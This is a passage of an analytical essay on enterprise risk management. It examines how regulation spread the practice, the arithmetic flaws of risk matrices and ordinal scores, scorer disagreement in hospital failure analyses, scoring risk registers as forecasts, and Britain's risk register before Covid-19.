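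Only the insurers' law required something close to the whole practice, and it applied to a single industry. The European Union's Solvency II rules have required something similar of European insurers since 2016. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large financial institutions to have a risk committee on the board, though no evidence supported that requirement when Congress passed it. The clearest mandate outside finance was a German law of the late 1990s, cited by Power, that required companies to set up a monitoring system to identify risks. Beasley and Pagach conclude that many regulators have told boards to take responsibility for overseeing risk without requiring them to adopt enterprise risk management.

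So regulators didn't impose the practice on most companies, but they did make it convenient. An audit committee that has to discuss risk policies needs some to discuss, and a company that has to describe its board's risk oversight doesn't want to report having none. COSO's framework gave both something they could use. The effect reached beyond the companies that the rules covered. The New York Stock Exchange lets a board assign risk oversight to another committee, but Beasley and colleagues report that most public companies, including those listed elsewhere, assigned it to the audit committee. That made the directors who deal with accountants responsible for overseeing risk, which is much what one would expect from Power's history.

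The case for these rules rests mostly on disasters. Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers are good evidence that boards can miss enormous risks, but they don't show whether companies with a risk committee, or with eight components of risk management, miss fewer of them.

A practice can spread by rule and still work, so Power's history can't show that enterprise risk management fails. Drivers in many countries wear seat belts because the law makes them, and seat belts save lives, though engineers had tested them in crashes. The history does weaken an argument from popularity. If firms had copied enterprise risk management after watching competitors profit from it, its spread would be some evidence of its value. Its spread is much weaker evidence if they adopted it because a stock exchange or a rating agency expected something of the kind.

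The timing also weakens the critics' case. James Lam's appointment as chief risk officer and Chase Manhattan's new system both came years before Sarbanes-Oxley, and Chase acted because of a business problem. In banking, regulatory and business motives are hard to separate. Since 1996 supervisors have let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against market losses, and Power notes that this kind of risk management gave banks a rational basis for contesting supervisors' capital requirements. Leslie, writing in the trade magazine *StrategicRisk* after the crisis, thought it debatable whether regulation or business needs had done more to drive adoption in finance, but he called the Basel II accords, the international capital rules for banks that followed the 1996 change, a key factor.

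Enterprise risk management has not become universal either. The Internal Audit Foundation reports that the share of organisations claiming complete enterprise risk management processes rose from 9% in 2010 to 34% in 2023. If rules had forced companies to adopt them, far more than a third would presumably claim to have them by now.

### Which organisations adopt it

Studies of adopters can show whether regulation matters after accounting for other differences between organisations. In an early study, *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management* (2003), André Liebenberg and Robert Hoyt compared 26 US firms that had announced the appointment of a chief risk officer with similar firms that had not. According to Bromiley and colleagues' summary, firms with more debt were more likely to make the appointment. The finance argument predicts this, because a large loss is more dangerous to a firm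 that already owes a lot.

The sample was small, and appointing a chief risk officer is an unreliable sign that a firm practices enterprise risk management. Beasley and Pagach point out that banks, insurers and utilities often appoint one without having the practice in place. Some firms may make the appointment mainly to impress investors. Other firms have the practice but give the job to an executive with a different title, so a search for chief risk officers will miss them.

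In *Enterprise risk management: An empirical analysis of factors associated with the extent of implementation* (2005), Mark Beasley, Richard Clune and Dana Hermanson asked heads of internal audit to place their organisation on a five-step scale from "no plans exist" to "complete ERM is in place". In the 123 responses they used, organisations were further along if they were larger, had a chief risk officer, had a more independent board, or worked in banking or insurance. The result for banking and insurance could support either side, because supervisors watch these businesses closely, but the businesses also make their money by taking on risk and so have more to gain from managing it well.

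Paape and Speklé (2012), in *The Adoption and Design of Enterprise Risk Management Practices*, went further and asked which parts of the practice seemed to help, using survey answers from 825 organisations based in the Netherlands. PwC, the firm that wrote COSO's framework, helped collect the data, so the study was not the work of COSO's opponents. Paape and Speklé measured adoption on a five-stage scale close to Beasley's, and measured effectiveness by asking respondents to grade their own organisation's risk management out of ten. The average grade was 6.4, and about a fifth of respondents judged their system insufficient.

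How fully an organisation had adopted enterprise risk management was related to its regulatory environment, which supports Power's argument. It was also related to the organisation's ownership, industry and internal characteristics, so regulation is only part of the explanation.

To study effectiveness, Paape and Speklé looked only at organisations that had adopted enterprise risk management, so that respondents would have roughly the same thing in mind when they graded it. They found no evidence that applying the COSO framework improved the grade. They also found no support for what they call COSO's "mechanistic view", in which an organisation sets its risk appetite and tolerances and then steers by them. Grades were higher where organisations assessed and reported their risks more often, and where they used quantitative techniques.

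The finding on risk appetite fits Power's view that the thermostat is a poor model of an organisation, while the finding on quantitative techniques fits Hubbard's view. But both findings rest on managers' opinions of their own systems, so Hubbard's warning about placebos applies. A manager who receives frequent reports full of figures may feel well informed without being so. The selection problem applies as well. The lack of an observed effect from COSO should also be treated with caution. Only about a fifth of all the organisations surveyed used any of the framework, and those that did may have graded themselves more strictly because they had a longer list of things to get right.

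In a later survey of 596 Dutch organisations, Paape and Speklé wrote that risk management as a field "lacks sound theory" and cited Power's 2009 essay in support. They again had to rely on respondents' opinions of their own systems.

Beasley, Branson and Pagach examined whether organisations adopt enterprise risk management for show. They reasoned that an organisation responding only to outside expectations would do the bare minimum, while one that wanted to use the practice would involve its board and senior managers. In 645 responses from executives, organisations with more mature programmes were more likely to have a board committee responsible for risk, a formal policy, training for executives and an annual report to the board on the largest risks. The researchers conclude that boards, especially outside finance, are doing more than appearances require. They also found that private firms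 were more inclined than public ones to see strategic value in the practice, although public firms face more outside pressure.

Regulation alone doesn't easily explain the result for private firms. The survey's main conclusion is less secure. Power would expect any organisation that wanted a good audit trail to have a committee, a policy, a training course and an annual report. The survey also relied on executives to describe both the programme and its benefits, so it can't show whether a board uses its annual report or only files it.

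Researchers who spend years inside an organisation are better placed to see the difference. *Recoupling Work Beyond COSO* (2022), a long-term case study, describes an organisation whose risk management practice took shape under successive outside templates. Earlier researchers had argued that everyday risk management work inevitably drifts away from the templates' ideal. In this organisation the two came to match, because some of its people linked each new template to the one before. The study covers only one organisation, but it shows that a practice can begin with an outside template and still become part of the work.

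## Whether risk scores measure risk

An organisation can use a practice every day and still get wrong answers from it. Checking the bed maker's risk matrix means comparing its scores with the risks themselves, and part of that comparison needs only arithmetic. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) does the arithmetic, measuring risk by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause.

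He found that a single score can cover very different risks, a problem he calls range compression. On the bed maker's scales, a 4% chance of losing $20 million and a 50% chance of losing $50 million both score 16. Their expected losses are $0.8 million and $25 million a year, but the board would see the same red cell for both.

The colours also give a reliable ranking for few pairs of risks. In a grid with two rows and two columns, suppose a risk is high if its probability and severity are both in the upper half of their scales, low if both are in the lower half, and medium otherwise. Every high risk has a larger expected loss than every low one, but a medium risk can have a larger expected loss than a high one or a smaller one than a low one. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, a quarter are high and a quarter are low, so only one random pair in eight has one of each. In every other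 pair, the two risks either share a colour or may be ranked wrongly. Cox suggests that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs.

### When the low risk is the larger one

Poor resolution would be tolerable if the colours were usually right when they differed. Cox showed that they can be wrong every time. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example, which uses the same grid of four cells. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and severe events are rarer than mild ones, so that severity equals a constant minus probability. If the constant is 0.75 and each scale splits at 0.5, the risks look like this:

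| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The risks in the low cell have probabilities from 0.25 to 0.5 and expected losses from 0.125 to 0.141. Every risk in the medium cells has an expected loss below 0.125. Probability and loss have a fixed sum on this line, so their product, the expected loss, is largest when they are equal. A risk on the line rates medium only if one of them is high, which makes the other low and the product smaller.

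Anyone who uses the ratings to pick the larger of a low risk and a medium risk will therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. If the risks lie evenly along the line, four pairs in nine mix the two ratings, and a user who tosses a coin for the pairs with equal ratings will be right only 28% of the time overall. The same reversal occurs for any constant between 0.5 and 1. The reversal requires the risks to lie close to such a line, and a looser scatter would produce some correct comparisons.

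Larger grids can reverse a ranking too. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first rates medium overall because each spill is negligible, while the second rates high.

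Expected loss may be the wrong measure. Stulz's argument about deadweight costs gives a company good reason to fear one large loss more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose that a severity of 1 stands for $60 million. The bed maker's board, which has a limit of $25 million for any single event, might sensibly rank a 20% chance of losing $33 million above a 37.5% chance of losing $22.5 million, even though the first risk has a smaller expected loss. That would justify the ratings of severe, rare events. But a 70% chance of losing $3 million also rates medium, above the same 37.5% chance of losing $22.5 million, and a fear of large losses makes that ranking harder to defend.

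Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a measure of risk has to include how much the decision maker minds each outcome, and that the colours in a risk matrix mean nothing unless the decision maker sets them. He describes a US Army matrix that weights consequence at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, with no explanation for the weights. A board could meet his objection by choosing its own weights, but it would first have to decide how much worse a $50 million loss is than a $5 million one, which it can avoid doing by scoring losses from 1 to 5.

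The worst reversals occur when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as with the bed maker's many late deliveries and few factory fires. This pattern is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many, if not most, of the settings where people use a matrix, because organisations have already worked to make the most harmful events rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much damage this does in practice, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They rated severity by judgment and frequency mostly from prevalence among donors. Severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. But the matrix, which had five levels of severity and six of frequency, put the infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while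 no infection rated low had a risk above 3. The risks of infections rated low still covered a thousandfold range.

The test was easy to pass, because the severity figures came from the same categories that determined each infection's place on the grid, which built in some agreement, and because none of the infections rated high or very high. The researchers found a reversal, in which a lower risk gets a higher rating, only after generating four imaginary infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, well below that of a real virus that rated low. The researchers concluded that the matrix is worth keeping if it informs decisions but doesn't determine them. The reversal Cox described can happen, but his extreme example is a poor guide to how often it happens on a finer grid.

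### What three times four means

The bed maker also multiplies likelihood by impact, which is a separate problem because its scores are ordinal. They give the order of the categories but not the distances between them. Krisper gives the ranks in a sports event as another example of an ordinal scale. Second place does not mean the runner took twice as long as the winner, and nobody can work out the times from the places.

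Any five increasing numbers could label the five levels of likelihood and impact as well as 1 to 5 do, so a ranking that depends on the labels doesn't come from the risks. Suppose a strike scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a product recall scores 2 and 5. Multiplying gives 12 for the strike and 10 for the recall, so the strike ranks higher. If the company had labelled its levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the strike would score 15 and the recall 20. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, both would score 32.

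Hospitals often assess risk with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the "risk priority number". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why these numbers are hard to interpret. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. If a failure scores 8 for both probability and detection, raising its severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. If it scores 3 for probability and 8 for detection, raising its severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

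The results can affect serious decisions. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) analyses a published oil-drilling example with three possible consequences of a well losing fluid. The matrix has six levels on each scale. Most companies give the worst level the highest number, but some make 1 the worst, so the risk with the lowest product of the two scores ranks first. The table also shows expected losses, calculated from the paper's probabilities and typical losses.

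| Outcome | Probability | Loss, $ million | Expected loss, $ million | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 20 (ranks first) | 6 (ranks second) |
| Loss of control of the well | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 15 (ranks second) | 8 (ranks last) |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 12 (ranks last) | 5 (ranks first) |

Reversing the numbers moves the blowout from last place to first. Thomas and colleagues also moved the boundaries between the levels, which changed the ranking under most numbering schemes. They criticise the open-ended top category because it puts a $20 million loss at the same level as a $50 billion one, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

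"The Risk of Using Risk Matrices" reviews 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers' library, all published since 2000, that recommended risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated their use. The count excludes repeated examples. Five of the papers gave greater risks lower scores, and the rest gave them higher scores. The sample shows what engineers recommended in print, which may differ from what oil companies did.

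Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who defends the matrix, replies in *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023) that a "blowout" has many possible causes and consequences, so it is too vague to assess with any tool. He accepts that multiplying the scores is a mistake, but says organisations can easily stop doing it.

Clearer descriptions might help assessors agree, but they wouldn't prevent the reversal, which happens even when the probabilities and losses are fixed. If the drillers add their scores instead of multiplying them, the reversal disappears, and severe fluid loss ranks first whichever way they number the levels. But the blowout still ranks no higher than the loss of control, despite having twice the expected loss. To correct that, the company would also have to change its scales.

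### Repairing the grid

Cox proposed rules for a more consistent matrix, with the basic requirement that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the consequences, one of which is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell sits directly above a green cell, with the boundary at a probability of 0.5, and both cover severities from 0.5 to 1. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.95 is green and has an expected loss of 0.47. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.55 is red, but its expected loss is only 0.28.

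Cox also requires that a small rise in probability and severity not move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks share a colour as far as the grid allows. With three colours and equal-sized cells, a three-by-three grid and a four-by-four grid each have only one colouring that meets all his conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red (one cell on the smaller grid, a block of four on the larger), and the remaining cells are yellow.

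If risks are spread evenly over the larger grid, its colours show which of two risks is greater in about 22% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% on the four-cell grid. In return, the company has to accept some odd-looking ratings. For example, the bottom row includes every probability up to 25%, so a 20% chance of the worst loss on the scale must be rated green, which few boards would accept. All 30 of the oil papers broke at least one of Cox's rules.

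A more practical repair is a logarithmic scale, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. If each level of likelihood and impact is five times the one below, the expected losses within any cell vary by a factor of at most 25. If the company adds the two scores, a risk with a total of 7 may still have a smaller expected loss than one with a total of 6, but not than one with a total of 5. This limits the errors, except at the ends of the scales, where the categories may be open-ended.

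The illustrative scale from Curtis and Carey doesn't have such regular steps. Level 4 covers frequencies that vary by a factor of 12.5, while levels 2 and 3 together cover only a factor of four. A company could easily redraw the boundaries, but it would also need an impact scale with equal ratios. That is possible for money but much harder for reputation or injuries.

Adding scores together doesn't fix a score that people can interpret in two ways. Krisper describes how the international safety standard for car electronics rates hazards by adding scores for severity, exposure and controllability. An assessor can judge exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time, and the choice can change the score entirely. According to Krisper, lowering a borderline score can halve the effort of developing a part.

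### Whether two assessors agree

Britain's National Health Service wants a risk matrix to give consistent results when staff in different roles use it. The international standard on risk assessment techniques recommends the matrix, but Vatanpour and colleagues point out that the standard also lists "significant variation between raters" among the matrix's limitations.

Part of the variation comes from how people interpret words. Thomas and colleagues report an experiment by Budescu and colleagues (2009) in which guidelines told participants that "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. Participants still gave the phrase values from 43% to 99%. A scale that offers only words such as "likely" and "possible", without definitions, is unlikely to produce more agreement. Definitions also differ between papers. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one of the oil papers and more than once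 in ten years in another.

Better evidence on reliability comes from hospitals. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two groups, at separate teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust, to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups included several professions, and they worked in parallel. They agreed on the main steps in the process. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, they did not reach similar conclusions about what could fail or how severe the failures would be.

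This comparison covers only two groups, and some of their differences may reflect real differences between the hospitals. But it weakens a common defence of subjective scores, that discussion corrects individual errors, because each group had discussed its scores and the results still depended on which group did the work. Staff elsewhere had a similar impression. For *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed 21 people, almost all pharmacists, who led work on medicines in British hospitals. One of them, quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, said that the scoring team must keep the same members because the method is so subjective that "things change dramatically" if the members change.

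Shebl and colleagues also compared the two groups' analyses with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were kinds of failure the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither group had thought of. The groups mostly expected the failures they had listed to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The groups gave most failures middling or high severity scores, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none.

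The incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report every error. Staff also rate severity after seeing what happened to the patient, whereas the groups had to imagine the possible harm. There were too few incidents for the lack of a significant correlation between the two sets of scores to prove much. The comparison gives a reason to doubt the groups' scores, but it can't show how wrong they were.

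Scores also tend to bunch in the middle of a scale. In six of the oil papers with enough data, Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores were not at either end of the scale. They take this as evidence that assessors avoid extreme values, which narrows the range of scores further. But if people used a five-point scale evenly, 60% of their scores would fall on the three middle levels, so the 52% for consequences shows no such tendency. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found evidence in industry data that assessors rate likelihoods too near the middle and consequences too high.

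Talbot thinks the bunching reflects real life, because a company that faced many likely catastrophes would either fix them or go out of business, and nobody bothers to record unlikely, minor risks. This may well explain part of the pattern. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the scores with how often the events later occurred, which can't be done with the oil papers' scores alone.

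### What people learn from a matrix

Even accurate scores help a board only if its members understand them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). In the first, participants saw flood risks either on one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions about how the risks compared. Those with a standard matrix got 7.60 right on average, not significantly more than the 7.21 of those who read the text. Those whose matrix had cells that grew towards the top right did slightly better, averaging 7.75.

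The scales were logarithmic, with each level five times the one below. In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone about the fivefold steps. Participants who saw the 1 to 5 labels got an average of 7.61 answers right, and those who saw the 1 to 625 labels got 10.39. The difference remained when the researchers removed the questions that participants could answer by reading the labels alone.

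The ordinary numbers make unequal changes look equal. One safety measure might cut the chance of a flood from 30% to 15%, and another might cut the chance of a different flood from 0.5% to 0.1%, yet each lowers the likelihood score by one. Labels that show the size of the steps make the difference much easier to see, so companies that adopt logarithmic scales should probably change their labels too. Otherwise they may improve the arithmetic but confuse the board. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary ones.

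The participants were members of the public, and few had used a risk matrix before, so experienced risk managers might do better. But directors often see a matrix only a few times a year, and even with the best labels, participants got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

Colour causes another error. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports in a leaflet that people prefer actions that move a risk into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The bed maker's managers might therefore spend money moving a borderline risk from red to amber when the same money would reduce another risk by more but leave it red.

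### Whether it is good enough for sorting

Talbot thinks critics blame the matrix for decisions it was never meant to determine. Because ISO 31000 separates analysing risks from deciding what to do about them, he says, a risk's colour doesn't automatically determine its funding. A competent assessor also uses other evidence, such as past incidents or a written study of threats. He calls Cox's four-cell grid unrepresentative of what organisations use, and points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them. He thinks a quick method may be all a company needs for simple matters such as lifting heavy boxes.

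The argument that more demanding methods take too much time has some support from hospitals. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of children's hospital care, staff proposed 19 topics for analysis over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time, and a more demanding method would not have helped with those.

Talbot's other advice makes the ranking more important than his defence suggests. He recommends treating the ten highest-priority risks well, and says this usually deals adequately with the next twenty. If a company chooses those ten by colour or score, its spending does depend on the matrix. He also argues that many successful organisations use risk matrices, but that doesn't show whether the matrices contributed to their success.

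At a presentation of the oil study, some engineers instead defended matrices as good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that using them leads to "the wrong conversation". But Thomas and colleagues, including Bratvold, concede in a footnote that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. They found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions, according to an industry magazine's summary, JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*.

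Sorting risks is the most defensible use of a grid. On a grid that follows Cox's rules, the bed maker could act on red risks, leave green ones alone and make a numerical estimate for the rest. It would no longer multiply scores or rank yellow risks against each other, so much of the arithmetical criticism would no longer apply, although a single colour would still cover a wide range of losses. The remaining danger is that an assessor puts a serious risk in a green cell, where nobody looks at it again. A better grid can't prevent this, because the assessor misjudges the risk before placing it on the grid.

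A cut-off score doesn't offer much protection either. Hospitals that use failure mode and effects analysis disagree about which scores make a failure high-risk. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5, and the hospitals didn't all use the same scales.

A team may already have the separate scores it needs to measure how reliable its scoring is. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists independently scored every possible failure. The team then discussed the differences until it agreed on a single set of scores, but it did not formally record how much the physicists' scores had differed.

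## Whether risk registers anticipate what goes wrong

Two assessors who agree on every score may both be wrong about what will happen. Testing their accuracy requires keeping old risk registers and comparing them with later events.

### Scoring a register as a set of forecasts

A risk register entry can be scored only if it can turn out true or false. "Loss of motor supplier, likelihood 4" is too vague to score. An entry that could be scored is "There is a 10% chance that our motor supplier delivers nothing for 30 days in a row before 31 December 2027", because anyone with the delivery records could tell whether that happened. The assessor should also record which precautions the figure assumes, since a precaution may prevent the event.

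With enough entries like this, the bed maker can check its calibration. It can also calculate a Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The score is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the bed maker made four forecasts for one year.

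| Event during the year | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor supplier fails | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Product recall | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Strike | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Cyberattack stops production | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The gaps add up to 0.70, so the score is 0.175. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and someone who answered 25% to everything would have scored 0.1875, almost as good as the company's managers, without knowing anything about the individual risks. This comparison is useful because calibration alone is easy to achieve. If one risk in ten occurs, an assessor who gives every risk 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the board which risks to worry about.

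The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If the chance of a strike really is 30%, a manager who reports 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21, while one who reports 10% can expect 0.25. Executives who negotiate their risks out of the red, high-risk corner of a chart face no such penalty.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A single register is too small to show much about whether its estimates are accurate. Suppose the bed maker lists 20 independent risks and gives each a 10% chance of occurring within a year, so that it expects two events. If the estimates are right, five or more events will occur in only about 4% of years, so the board could reasonably treat five as a warning that the estimates are too low. But if the true probability is 20%, twice what the managers think, fewer than five events will still occur in 63% of years, and the board would see nothing unusual.

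With five years of registers, the company would have 100 risk-years and could set the warning threshold at 16 events, which again gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true probability is 20%, this test detects the error about 87% of the time. For risks with a stated probability of 1%, a test of similar power needs about 1,000 risk-years, which would take a 20-risk register about 50 years to accumulate. A bank that forecasts its trading losses every day collects 100 forecasts in about five months.

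These calculations assume that the risks are independent, but risks within one company rarely are. Suppose the 20 risks fall into four independent groups of five, and a single cause triggers everything in a group, as one fire might stop production, delay deliveries and breach a loan. Even if every estimate of 10% were correct, the company would see five or more events in 34% of years. To test its estimates, it would need many more years of data, or would have to forecast the causes instead of the consequences.

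The Brier score also does little to distinguish good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, an assessor who correctly says 3% can expect an average score of 0.0291, and one who says it will never happen can expect 0.0300. Only the first assessor would have told the board to prepare, but decades of records might not be enough to show which of them was more accurate.

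### Britain's register before Covid-19

Covid-19 provides the best-documented comparison of a risk register with a later disaster. The British government keeps a classified assessment of emergencies that could plausibly strike the country, and has published a public version since 2008. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) rates each risk's impact and its likelihood over five years, and plots the risks on a five-by-five matrix.

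Before Covid-19, the UK's National Risk Register warned of "a high probability of a flu pandemic occurring", in which up to half the population might have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people might die. It rated the spread of an emerging infectious disease, such as Zika, within the UK as less likely, and expected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. An early edition also judged that a new disease like SARS was unlikely to spread to the UK, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK. Covid-19, which is caused by a relative of the SARS virus, went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain.

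Whether the government's forecast failed depends on which entry it is judged against. The death toll was well within the published range for "a respiratory pandemic" but some two thousand times the stated maximum for "a new disease other than flu". A company could likewise excuse its own register by choosing, after a loss, which entry the loss belonged under, so the entries have to be clearly defined beforehand.

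The likelihoods are even harder to judge. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. Officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That comes to 14% over the register's five years and 95% over a century. "High probability" describes 95% far better than 14%. The coronavirus pandemic in 2020 doesn't refute either figure or show that a flu pandemic was less likely. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, considers flu the greatest pandemic risk, both then and now.

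The real failure concerned severity. The classified assessments contained the same contrast as the public register for years.

| Assessment | Assumed deaths, pandemic flu | Assumed deaths, emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department had based its emerging-disease scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which ended before it became a pandemic. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The number in the register therefore looked much more certain than the evidence justified, which is the problem Aven sees in reporting a probability without the strength of the evidence. A government description of the scenario, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), called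 sustained human-to-human spread of a new airborne disease "possible", but nobody estimated how many people it would kill, so planners had no figure to plan for.

### A scenario or a prediction

In their defence, officials said each entry described a "reasonable worst case", which they meant planners to read as a scenario and not as a prediction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. The system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly.

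The flu preparations did not adapt well to Covid-19. According to Hallett, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, when Covid-19 arrived. The planners had assumed that a single scenario would represent all pandemics, and had concentrated on coping with mass illness instead of preventing it. They therefore gave little thought to large-scale testing and contact tracing. The emerging-disease scenario did assume that contact tracing would contain the outbreak, but it covered only a small outbreak. No entry described a pandemic-scale outbreak of a disease that might respond to contact tracing.

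The defence also makes the register harder to test, because no event can prove its entries wrong if they aren't predictions. Yet the government used them to decide what to prepare for, much as it would have used predictions. Deirdre Hine had warned of this confusion in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu.

Hallett finds that SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that an outbreak like Covid-19 could happen. She therefore rejects some witnesses' description of it as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. An inquiry held after 200,000 deaths is bound to notice the warnings of such an outbreak and may underrate how many warnings concerned other risks. But some criticism of the risk assessment predates the pandemic. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials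 used the assessment only "variably" to decide how to prevent or reduce risks. In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that its method didn't capture well enough how one risk could set off another.

Hallett found that neglecting connected risks did serious damage. Officials had assessed a pandemic as a health emergency, without working out what would follow if the government closed much of the economy to contain it. When officials returned to the question in 2022, they noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. Hallett also criticised the assessments for overlooking people made more vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and for being poorly connected to the plans meant to follow from them.

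### What the engineers recommended

According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, the secretariat commissioned engineers in 2021 to examine the 2019 assessment. This was the assessment's first external review, and it came at least thirteen years after the government began publishing a register. The engineers recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. For the bed maker, that might mean planning for motor shortages of two weeks, two months and a year, since eight weeks of stock would cover the first two but not the third.

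They also advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because likelihood is hard to assess with confidence across so many kinds of risk. They would look first at the possible impact and how well prepared the country is. Hallett agrees, as did several scientific advisers who gave evidence.

This is sensible where nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. But planners can imagine more catastrophes than any budget will cover, and if they ignore likelihood, they need another reason to leave most of them out. Even the assessment that Hallett criticises included only scenarios above a minimum likelihood. A rough probability, with a range that reflects the uncertainty, would help planners set that threshold, and they could still prepare for an unlikely pandemic because of the number of people it might kill.

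A correct entry doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that the health and social care sector might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The warning was right, but the department told the inquiry that it lacked the resources to do enough about it. In Wales, the scores in the government's register indicated that it had become better able to limit the impact of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the senior Welsh civil servant, conceded that the risks were too general, that the register had probably given "some inappropriate assurance" and that the scores should have been higher.

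The British case shows how a register can name the right type of emergency and still misdirect preparations, because the scenario used to plan for it is misleading. The case can't provide a success rate. The inquiry examined one event because it was a disaster, and didn't count the floods, storms and cyberattacks that the register may have anticipated well.

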